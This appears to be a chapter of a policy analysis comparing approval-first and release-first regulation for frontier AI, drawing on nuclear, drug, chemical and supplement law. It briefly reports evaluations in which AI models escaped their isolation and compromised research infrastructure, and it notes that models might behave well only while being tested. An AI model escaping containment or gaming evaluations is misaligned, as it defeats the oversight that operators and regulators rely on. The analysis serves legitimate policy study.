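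In the US, a reactor design that differs significantly from the older water-cooled plants must satisfy section 50.43(e) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules. The applicant normally has to show, through analysis, tests, experience or a combination of them, that each safety feature works and that the features work acceptably together. The applicant also needs enough data to check the computer models used in the safety analysis, both in normal operation and in specified accidents.

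If the applicant lacks those data, it can build a prototype plant and test that. The Commission may then impose extra requirements on the plant's site, safety features and operation to protect the public and the staff during testing. The applicant must still prove its case before the Commission approves the design, but it can gather the proof under conditions meant to keep an accident small. The Commission already knows enough to set those conditions, because distance from a town and a limit on power reduce the harm from many kinds of accident, including some the designers did not foresee.

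A cautious trial of an AI model could follow the same plan, with a sealed computing environment in place of a remote site. Recent experience suggests that such containment is less dependable than distance and concrete. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking evaluations in which the company had reduced its models' safeguards to measure the full risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluator may therefore first have to show that the limits on the model will hold.

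### Which conditions frontier AI meets in 2026

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell listed the features of the drug industry that make approval regulation workable there, and doubted that frontier AI had enough of them. They thought this could change. Some of the features come partly from the law itself, such as the rule that companies register a drug before testing it on people.

**An identifiable product.** Frontier AI partly meets this condition. A drug regulator approves a specific molecule and can combine results from thousands of patients because they all take it. AI developers and their customers keep changing a model's parameters, instructions and tools, and any of these changes may alter the risk. The GPT-4 Turbo experiment showed that a regulator that approved the model alone could miss a great deal. Current proposals require new documents or tests after a material change, which is workable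 for a model on its developer's servers but not for one whose weights have been published.

**An identifiable company.** This condition holds for the developers of frontier models. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell thought that high costs would probably keep the field small, though cheaper methods might let many more organisations in. So far, high costs have kept the field small for the most capable models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier laboratories, few enough for a regulator to know each one well. Far more companies build products on top of these models, and they may make decisions that affect safety without the expertise or access to test them.

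**Measurable risk.** Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure them and estimate how often they occur. Drug trials are large enough for ordinary statistics to work. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign useful probabilities to the worst AI risks, or even list them all. They compare red-teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. People designed those tests around the scenarios they could imagine, and did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

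The lack of an agreed way to measure danger is still the weakest point of default-deny for frontier AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear facilities, which regulators sort into hazard categories with matching safeguards, and finds no comparable way to identify when a model becomes dangerous. It proposes that government agencies publish such a scale within six months. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human guidance. Tests for hacking and biological weapons are more developed, but nobody has agreed on those either.

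**Observable testing.** The FDA knows when a company starts a trial, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians usually do too. An AI developer can run thousands of tests in private and choose which ones to report. Banks are a better model of openness, since US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Some AI companies now let outsiders in. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, but the company invited them voluntarily. The public also knows little about what the government checks. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it. Outsiders can therefore observe testing only where a developer chooses to cooperate.

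**Observable development.** Unapproved medicines are hard to sell on a large scale, partly because insurers will not pay for them. Training a frontier model requires a large data centre, whose operator would almost certainly notice the work, so Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could detect big training runs through the companies that supply the computing power. A developer's internal use of a finished model is much harder to observe. Unlike a drug company's abandoned compounds, an unreleased model can still cause harm, because a thief can copy it and because accidents can happen in internal testing, as in OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face. Authorities could make large training runs visible by requiring reports, but they would need people inside the companies to monitor internal use.

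**Enforceability.** A government can fine a large domestic company or order it to switch off a service, but it has much less power over a foreign laboratory or people who have downloaded a model's weights. This condition therefore holds for hosted models from domestic companies but not for many other models. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter more for AI than for medicines, because an unapproved drug mainly endangers those who take it, while a single dangerous model could harm people in many countries.

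Carpenter and Ezell saw enforceability and the lack of well-defined, measurable risks as the greatest obstacles, and thought the second might be more important. A new law could improve several of the other conditions by requiring companies to register models, admit examiners and report training runs, but it cannot supply a valid measure of catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that waiting for one is also dangerous, because US drug regulation advanced after disasters, whereas society might not recover from the worst AI disasters in time to learn from them.

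### Proposals for frontier AI in the United States

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans for federal law eight days apart. Both would make developers test their strongest models and report the results. The plans differ on whether anyone could stop a release.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a law covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a document on each significantly more capable model when they released it, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, each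 developer would have to start engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the developer's best models and unredacted reports, and would publish an assessment.

Anthropic offers several options for enforcement. In one, a government agency could act on any of four findings:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
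- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse of this power, lawmakers could make the agency go to court first, or forbid it from acting on its own view of the risk.

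Under the list, the agency has grounds to act if a developer skips or obstructs the evaluation. But if a qualified evaluator with plenty of time and access does good work and reports that nobody can tell whether the model is dangerous, none of the four grounds applies and the release can go ahead. Such a regime is default-deny when the evaluation is missing or obstructed, but default-allow when the result is inconclusive. In O'Connor's terms, the developer bears the burden of producing evidence, while whoever wants to stop the model bears the burden of persuasion.

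Amodei's June essay uses the FAA as its template and would have the government block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety". An aircraft maker must show that it meets the FAA's standards, and it gets no certificate if the evidence is unclear. But under the essay's specific proposal, the government could block a model only after determining, in light of third-party testing, that the risks are unacceptable, so the burden of persuasion would stay with the government.

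Amodei went further in November, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He proposed that government agencies or testers they license should examine every frontier model, and that the government should be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial release. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators and assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They might also have to wait for a set period before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

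His November plan would also control the pace of progress across the industry. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a post in a personal newsletter, describes his preferred method as blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security measures. This comes closer to default-deny, because beyond the threshold the developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. It still depends on a test that can detect when a model has reached the threshold, and the stricter rule never applies if evaluators underestimate the model.

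OpenAI's June plan, which Khan reproduces with a commentary, centres on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before releasing them to the public. It could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, such as a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

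If no adequate test existed, the developer could therefore release the model whether CAISI reported its uncertainty or ran out of time. In the second case, the result would match the 1938 drug law, which let a company sell a drug if the FDA had not objected within 60 days. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Liability and public disclosure would remain, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan also grants that the plan has an advantage because no single government office would stand between a company and the public. The drug lag gives some support to the concern about a single gatekeeper, though the FDA's faster reviews after 1992 suggest that money for staff can solve much of the problem.

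OpenAI has since moved towards stricter rules. In September it asked Congress for mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", along with common testing protocols and monitoring for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what a model's developers intend (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The word "gates" suggests that a model could fail, but leaves open who would judge it and whether a company could overrule that judgement. In a November essay, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI capabilities that would rise only as developers proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement.

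| | What would come before release | Who could stop a release | If a sound evaluation is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Approval to train, then proof that the model meets a list of requirements | The regulator | The model stays unreleased |
| Anthropic, June | Tests by the developer, with regular independent review | An agency or a court, on listed grounds | Release can proceed |
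| Amodei, November | Mandatory testing by the government or licensed testers | The government, which could also stop training | Depends on how the law defines unacceptable risk |
| OpenAI, June | Evaluation by CAISI | Only the developer | Release can proceed |

Any of these plans could also fail if Congress enacted its parts in the wrong order. OpenAI's June plan would replace state laws on the same risks with a federal one. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws quickly, while CAISI would need years to develop its evaluation methods, leaving a period with no working rules. Anthropic would keep the state laws unless Congress passed a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own strongest proposals.

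### Europe's postponed requirements

The European Union has already had to decide what to do about a legal duty that was due to begin before the technical standards were ready. Its AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess borrowers. A provider must have its system assessed against these requirements before selling it, but for most of the listed uses it can do the assessment itself. Carpenter and Ezell therefore distinguish this kind of control from approval regulation. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models.

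The high-risk requirements are broad and cover matters such as accuracy, human oversight and data quality. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were to turn them into detailed technical standards, and a provider that followed those standards could presume that it met the law. The standards were due in 2025 but fell behind schedule. Companies could still have tried to comply without them, at greater cost and with less certainty about what an authority would accept.

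Most of the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to start them only after it had confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, with final dates in case that took too long. The European Parliament and the member states' governments rejected that condition and agreed on fixed dates in May 2026. Whether or not the standards are finished, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

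The postponement spared providers from having to meet requirements that nobody had yet specified, but it also lets them sell high-risk systems until the new dates without showing that they meet those requirements.

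## Default-allow: releasing unless harm is shown

For now, Europe's postponement puts high-risk AI systems in the same position as most other products. A company can start selling a new chair or computer game without permission. If the product injures people, they can sue, and an authority can order it off the market.

### The case for releasing first

Supporters of default-allow argue that testing misses problems that emerge in use. A fault too rare to appear in a test may soon appear among a million users, and users do things that no tester thought of. OpenAI's staff discovered new kinds of failure in the company's long-task model only when they began working with it, and companies collect much of their safety evidence on driverless cars from public roads. If no available test can settle whether a product is safe, keeping it off the market may only prolong the ignorance. This argument works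 best for harms that are visible, limited and reversible, and works badly for cancers that appear decades later or a disaster too large to learn from.

Delaying a release also harms people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the policy newsletter Out of Control, responds to a remark by Kevin Hassett, the director of the US National Economic Council, that the government was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe". Its example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and it cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because they are blamed if a drug they approved kills someone, but hardly anyone blames them for patients who died waiting. The article argues that delaying a frontier model could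 do even more damage, because people would use it in medicine, cyber defence and the rest of the economy.

That comparison assumes officials would review AI about as slowly as they review drugs. A review lasting a few weeks would do much less harm than the delays the article describes, though it would also reveal less.

A gate without an agreed standard also gives officials wide discretion. If the law requires only that a model be safe, two officials can look at the same evidence and reach opposite decisions, and a company cannot know in advance what will satisfy them. Officials could also favour companies they like. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes the June 2026 executive order's rejection of licensing but worries that the government could still play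 favourites when it selects "trusted partners". If somebody knows what to require, written requirements like those the FAA set for the 787 battery reduce this discretion.

Large companies can most easily pay lawyers and wait for a licence, so licensing may protect them from competition. Out of Control predicts that start-ups, university laboratories and developers who publish their models would suffer most. A law can exempt small companies, and the few companies that now train the most capable models are mostly large anyway. But an exemption based on revenue would also cover a dangerous model from a small company.

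Companies still have reasons to be careful under default-allow. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will try to prevent that harm, and it usually knows more than a regulator about how to do so. It can also recall a faulty product, and the recall takes effect at once if the product is a model on its own servers.

Legal economists disagree about how much good liability does. Polinsky and Shavell (2015) are sceptical of product liability, although they say they do not want to abolish it for all widely sold products. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the damage is very large. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the prospect of a disaster costing ten times its assets deters it no more than one costing exactly its assets.

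### Licensing as a restraint on speech

In the United States, some critics also object that licensing a language model would restrict speech. Courts there presume that a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens, is unconstitutional. *Out of Control* argues that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech closely resembles a prior restraint.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and posting the source code online counted as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, because programmers use source code to communicate ideas to each other. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion does not bind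 later courts. The government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place.

A model's weights are harder to describe as speech than Bernstein's program, since people can understand very little by reading billions of numbers. Courts also give the government more freedom to regulate what software does than the ideas it expresses, so a rule about whether a model can hack into power stations would be easier to defend in court than a rule about its political answers.

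Even if a court accepted some form of licensing, it might not let the government put the burden of proof on the developer. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court considered a state law that required film distributors to get a censor's permission before a screening. It held that the censor must quickly either issue a licence or go to court, and must prove in court that the film lacks constitutional protection. Applied to AI, this rule would allow a short delay while the government prepared its case. If the evidence were inconclusive, the developer could release the model.

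### How US chemicals law put the burden on the regulator

Chemicals offer the best comparison between the two defaults, because US and European law have treated many of the same substances in opposite ways. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals but not pesticides, whose makers must run prescribed tests and register each product with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it.

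Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, explains that TSCA originally let companies go on selling tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market without any safety testing. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting to make it, but did not have to test it first. EPA staff often had to estimate a new chemical's toxicity from substances with a similar structure.

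To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, taking economic effects into account. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006), testimony from Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what the agency had to find before it could require testing. Existing data had to be insufficient and testing had to be necessary. The EPA also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was, or might be, substantial. For a chemical made in small quantities, the agency therefore needed some evidence of risk before it could require tests. A rule requiring testing took between 2 and 10 years to complete.

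The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because doctors had known for decades that it caused cancer. The agency began work in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and in 1989 ordered a staged ban on nearly all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and cost $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

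Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic. Their main objection was that TSCA required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The law listed possible measures, from warning labels up to a total ban, which carried the heaviest burden of proof because it was the strictest. According to the court, the EPA should have started with the mildest measure, worked out the costs and benefits of each, and shown that the weaker ones would not give adequate protection. Instead, it had compared only a world with no further regulation and a world with almost no asbestos.

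The Fifth Circuit also criticised how the EPA calculated the ban's benefits. The agency had counted lives saved only up to the year 2000, then justified the most expensive parts of the ban by citing later lives saved, which it had not counted. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The agency had also declined to assess the likely substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer. The court did let the EPA ban products that companies had already stopped making, and the agency later sought clarification on this point, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1992).

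The EPA never reissued the rule, and for the next 25 years it did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same section of the law. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* reported that the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals between 1976 and 2013. Many officials and campaigners concluded that no regulator could meet TSCA's burden if the EPA could not meet it for asbestos.

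Rothschild, who examined the EPA's archives, disputes this. The White House budget office had fought the EPA for years over whether the workplace safety agency should deal with asbestos instead, and the EPA had refused to put figures on many of the benefits of a ban. Rothschild argues that the EPA could have shown that the benefits exceeded the costs with information it already had. If Rothschild is right, the burden of proof was heavy, but the EPA could have met it. A regulator that bears this burden can lose a strong case through poor preparation, and the product stays on sale in the meantime.

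### The 2016 reform

Congress amended TSCA in 2016, partly because the chemical industry wanted relief from state rules. States had passed more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, and the industry's allies accepted a stronger federal law that would override more of them.

The EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" test and made it easier for the agency to order tests, and GAO notes that it set deadlines for reviews. But a company can still sell an existing chemical until the EPA acts. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States, 35 years after its first attempt. Companies challenged that rule in court too.

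The change for new chemicals was larger. Under the old law, a company could start production if the EPA took no action within 90 days. Now the company must wait until the EPA makes a formal finding about the risk. GAO found that the agency typically finished these reviews within 90 days less than 10% of the time. The EPA also missed all but one of the later deadlines for the first ten existing chemicals it reviewed, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. These delays keep new chemicals off the market while existing ones remain on sale, regardless of which are more dangerous.

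### "No data, no market" in Europe

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, makes companies responsible for producing data, under the rule "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year, whether old or new, must register it and submit safety data, with more required for larger quantities. Registration is not approval. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks that the required sections are filled in, then examines the quality of only some files.

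Those files have had many gaps. Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) assessed 1,814 files on chemicals with a volume of at least 1,000 tonnes a year in *REACH Compliance*, a study for the German government. They found 58% deficient and could reach no firm conclusion on 42%. Only one file met every requirement they checked. Most of the deficient files fell short on just one or two of the eight topics checked. In some cases the company had tested a different substance from the one it registered, or had not followed the official test guidelines. Many of the unclear files relied on data about similar chemicals, which may not be a good substitute.

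ECHA has found similar problems. Food Packaging Forum (2019) reports that in 2018 the agency requested more information for 211 of the 286 registrations it checked, though many of the checks targeted substances of possible concern. The requests usually work. According to ECHA, 1,235 (86%) of the 1,442 checks it had completed after about ten years ended with compliant data. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that the agency judged 70% of the replies it received in 2025 sufficient. In practice, a company could sell a chemical with an incomplete file until ECHA noticed the gap and asked for more.

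US regulators had much less data. In 1998 the EPA found that 43% of the chemicals sold in the largest quantities had no public data on basic toxicity, and only 7% had a complete set. The agency then asked companies to volunteer data on about 2,800 of these chemicals. EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* reports the response up to 2004.

| | Who had to act first | Data obtained | Main gaps |
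|---|---|---|---|
| US testing rules, to 2006 | The EPA, which had to justify each demand | Tests required for fewer than 200 of 62,000 existing chemicals | Companies had no duty to test most of the others |
| US voluntary programme, to 2004 | Companies that chose to take part | Commitments to supply data on 2,222 chemicals | 330 chemicals had no sponsor, and some promised data were late |
| EU REACH, high-volume files assessed by 2015 | Every company, before or while selling | Registration files with data on health and the environment | 58% deficient, 42% unclear, one complete |

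The figures on gaps are not directly comparable. REACH requires much more data on high-volume chemicals than the basic US set, so a file that fails in Europe may contain more data than one that would have counted as complete in the US programme. REACH clearly obtained more data on more chemicals, but its rule did not ensure that the data were good.

### Ephedra

Chemical injuries may take decades to appear, but ephedra, a plant extract people took to lose weight or improve athletic performance, could harm people within hours. Ephedra contains stimulants that raise blood pressure and heart rate.

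The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets US companies sell supplements without the FDA's approval, whereas the same substance sold as a new drug would need trials first. To remove a supplement, the agency may have to prove that it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk" when people use it as the label directs. The law explicitly places the burden of proof on the government.

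The FDA began receiving reports of injuries linked to ephedra in the early 1990s, and by 1997 it had more than 800. That year it proposed to limit the dose, stop companies from recommending long-term use and require warnings. GAO objected in 1999 that the reports did not adequately support the proposed limits on dose and duration, and the FDA withdrew most of the proposal in 2000. Later that year the physicians Christine Haller and Neal Benowitz published a review of 140 further reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They judged that ephedra had definitely, probably or possibly contributed to 87 of the cases, including ten deaths and 13 permanent disabilities.

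Companies had no duty to pass customer complaints on to the FDA. Metabolife, a leading seller, had told the agency that it knew of no adverse events. In 2002, during a criminal investigation, the company handed over records of more than 13,000 complaints.

Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had been taking ephedra, died of heatstroke in February 2003. The FDA announced a ban that December, and it took effect in April 2004, about seven years after the first proposal and more than ten years after the early reports. By then the agency had received reports of about 155 deaths, though such reports do not establish that ephedra was the cause. The research organisation RAND examined more than 16,000 reports and found only about 20 serious cases, including two deaths, with records good enough to point clearly to ephedra. The true toll could be lower than 155, because some of the people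 who died would have died anyway, or higher, because many injuries were never reported.

The burden of proof still mattered after the ban. In 2005 a federal judge ruled for a manufacturer because the FDA had not proved that low doses were dangerous. An appeals court restored the full ban in 2006. That year Congress also required supplement companies to report serious adverse events within 15 business days, so the FDA would no longer depend on companies' voluntary reports.

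### Does default-allow reward ignorance?

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that this default discourages companies from finding out whether their products are harmful. If a regulator needs evidence to act, a company that looks for hazards may supply the evidence against itself. Companies must also report certain bad results to the EPA, which makes testing even riskier for them.

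An invented example shows the incentive. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a serious hazard. If the hazard becomes known, restrictions and lawsuits will cost the company $100 million. If the company does not test, there is a 20% chance that someone else will discover any hazard that exists. The company's expected costs are:

- without the test: 0.1 × 0.2 × $100 million = $2 million;
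- with the test and a duty to report: $1 million + 0.1 × $100 million = $11 million.

The company saves $9 million by staying ignorant. Now suppose a default-deny law forbids sales without a clean test, and sales would earn $50 million. The company would earn nothing if it didn't test, but its expected profit from testing is 0.9 × $50 million − $1 million = $44 million, so it tests.

Liability does not necessarily correct this. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, points out that victims must show that a product caused their illness, which they usually cannot do if nobody has studied the product. Voluntary research may give them the proof they need, and even an excellent testing programme does not reliably protect the company from lawsuits. But *When All Else Fails* (Wagner, 2006) argues that lawsuits are sometimes the only way to encourage safety when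 manufacturers conceal what they know.

The default may also slow the development of tests. According to Wagner, the EPA spent more than ten years trying to get data on whether certain solvents damage the nervous system. Manufacturers supplied most of the critical comments, and the final rule in 1993 required tests on ten chemicals for only some of the effects that worried the agency.

One reply is that companies often do test but keep the results to themselves. When the EPA asked for data on high-volume chemicals, 59% of the existing studies it received, more than 6,800, had not been public. Secrecy was therefore a large part of the problem, and simply asking for the data reduced it. But these companies volunteered basic data, and their files contain little about hazards they never looked for.

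Forcing companies to disclose their results may also make them test less. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, use an economic model to show that firms learn more about risks when they may withhold bad results. In the example above, suppose that a clean result would raise the company's earnings by $5 million. Its expected gain from testing is 0.9 × $5 million = $4.5 million. The test is worth its $1 million cost if the company can hide a bad result, but not if it must report one, because that adds an average of $9 million to the cost. This is a reason to require testing as well as disclosure, since a company could otherwise avoid the duty to disclose by not testing.

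In the same model, the disclosure rule no longer matters under strict liability, where a company pays for harm even if it was not careless, because the company expects to pay whether or not it reveals the risk. This result depends on victims being able to prove what caused the harm, which Wagner says they often cannot.

Wagner also acknowledges exceptions. The EPA normally assumes that even a tiny dose of a cancer-causing chemical carries some risk. Companies have paid for research into how such chemicals work because the results could hardly make the rules stricter and might lead the EPA to relax them. Makers of breast implants funded more studies after losing lawsuits. In both cases, companies did research because the lack of evidence was costing them money. A regulator can therefore encourage testing without a full default-deny regime by assuming the worst about whatever a company has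 not tested.

Frontier AI developers test their models far more than many chemical companies tested their products. They need to know what a model can do to improve and sell it, and several publish results that reflect badly on their own models. Wagner's argument applies better to how thoroughly developers test than to whether they test at all. A developer can run a short test with weak tools, find little and report that result truthfully.

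### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that let developers release frontier models without proving them safe but require them to disclose information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own ways of managing risk while giving the government ways to check their claims. The main purpose is to produce evidence for future policy.

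California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a very capable model trained with fewer falls outside it. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether their safeguards are adequate, protect their model weights and manage internal use. They must follow this framework, review it every year and publish any important change within 30 days.

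When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It can publish this on the day of release. Normally every three months, it must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

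A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so the state might not hear about a theft until someone has used the model to hurt people.

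New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

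Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could catch a company that ignores its own framework, but a company with a weak framework will pass if the auditor checks only whether the company follows it.

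Ziosi says California still needs to strengthen its system of independent evaluation and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. These laws would have helped in the ephedra case, where the FDA lacked reports that a company already had. They do less about Wagner's problem, because they let developers choose most of their own tests and the results that would stop a release. Suppose a developer's framework allows release with extra safeguards when the tests are inconclusive. The developer can report that it does not know whether its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, describe its safeguards and release the model the same day.

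## Choosing the default and setting the standard of proof

Whether the default in the state laws is sensible depends on how likely false approvals and false refusals are and how much harm each would do.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that releasing a model to everyone brings a benefit of 1, and that a dangerous model also causes harm of 20. Before any testing, the chance that the model is dangerous is 10%. The average value of release is then

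1 − 0.10 × 20 = −1

Withholding the model is worth 0, which is more than releasing it is worth on average, so the developer should withhold it. More generally, if release brings a benefit B and has a chance p of causing harm H, it is worthwhile on average only if p is below B/H. Here B/H is 1/20, or 5%, so the right standard of proof is 95% confidence that the model is safe. If the harm were 2 instead of 20, the cut-off would be 50%, which is the "more likely than not" standard used in civil courts. The same cut-off sets the default when no evidence is available. The developer should release the model if its starting estimate of p is below 5% and withhold it if the estimate is above 5%.

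Now add a test that 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones pass. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe and 810 of those pass, while 100 are dangerous and 30 of those pass. Of the 840 that pass, 30 are dangerous, or about 3.6%. The value of releasing a model that has passed is

1 − 0.0357 × 20 = +0.29

The test is far from perfect, yet it reverses the decision. It also has a cost, because 90 safe models fail and stay unreleased.

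If safe and dangerous models pass equally often, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The result then provides no information, however demanding the test looks, and the decision depends on the starting estimate and the default. A test could be almost this uninformative if dangerous models recognise it and behave well until it is over.

The answer is sensitive to several of the assumptions:

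| Assumptions | Chance of danger at the decision | Average value of full release |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers, no test | 10% | −1.00 |
| Original numbers, after a pass | 3.6% | +0.29 |
| Harm of 5 instead of 20, no test | 10% | +0.50 |
| Harm of 30 instead of 20, after a pass | 3.6% | −0.07 |
| Starting chance of danger 20%, after a pass | 7.7% | −0.54 |
| 60% of dangerous models pass, after a pass | 6.9% | −0.38 |

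With the other numbers unchanged, a pass justifies release only if fewer than about 43% of dangerous models pass the test. Nobody can measure that rate for biological weapons, because measuring it would require a set of models already known to be dangerous.

A restricted release gives the developer a third choice. Suppose it brings a benefit of only 0.4, because fewer people can use the model, and limits the harm from a dangerous model to 3. Without any test, it is worth

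0.4 − 0.10 × 3 = +0.1

Restricted release is better than full release or no release. Even after the model passes the test, restricted and full release are almost tied, with an expected value of 0.29, and full release is clearly better only when the chance of danger is well below 3.5%. But restricted release also loses on average if there is more than a 6% chance that a dangerous model leaks and does the full harm of 20.

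### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The calculation so far leaves out the option of waiting, which may be worthwhile even when immediate release would bring a gain. Suppose that delaying a model that has passed the test would lose a fifth of the benefit but show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer would then release only the 96.4% of such models that are safe, each worth 0.8, for an average of 0.77, compared with 0.29 for releasing at once. If the developer learns nothing during the delay and releases the model anyway, the average is only 0.09, so a delay needs a plan for collecting evidence.

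Option value is economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that a government deciding whether to build on wild land should count this value, because it can still build later if it waits but cannot restore the wilderness if that turns out to be worth more. An irreversible step should therefore need a larger expected benefit than a reversible one.

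The same evidence can justify hosting a model but not publishing its weights, because a hosted release can be reversed. If the developer hosts the model, and can detect a danger and switch the model off after a harm of 2 instead of 20, full release without a test is worth about 1 − 0.10 × 2 = +0.8. If the developer publishes the weights, the harm remains 20 and the value remains −1.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, many sectors can adopt a productive new technology that people might misuse, and society learns about the risk over time. The best path is gradual, and adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. A more productive technology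 can also do more damage, so there is more to gain from learning about it before relying on it. Companies that do not pay for all the damage will not follow the best path on their own. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but generally does not fully correct this.

The right pace of adoption depends heavily on how people learn about the harm. If evidence comes from research or the passage of time, going slowly has little downside. If it comes mainly from use, slow adoption also slows learning, which is a case for going faster as long as society can reverse course. With frontier models, laboratory work can improve the tests, but some failures appear only in use. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, concludes that the best way to regulate depends critically on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits.

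### Deciding without a probability

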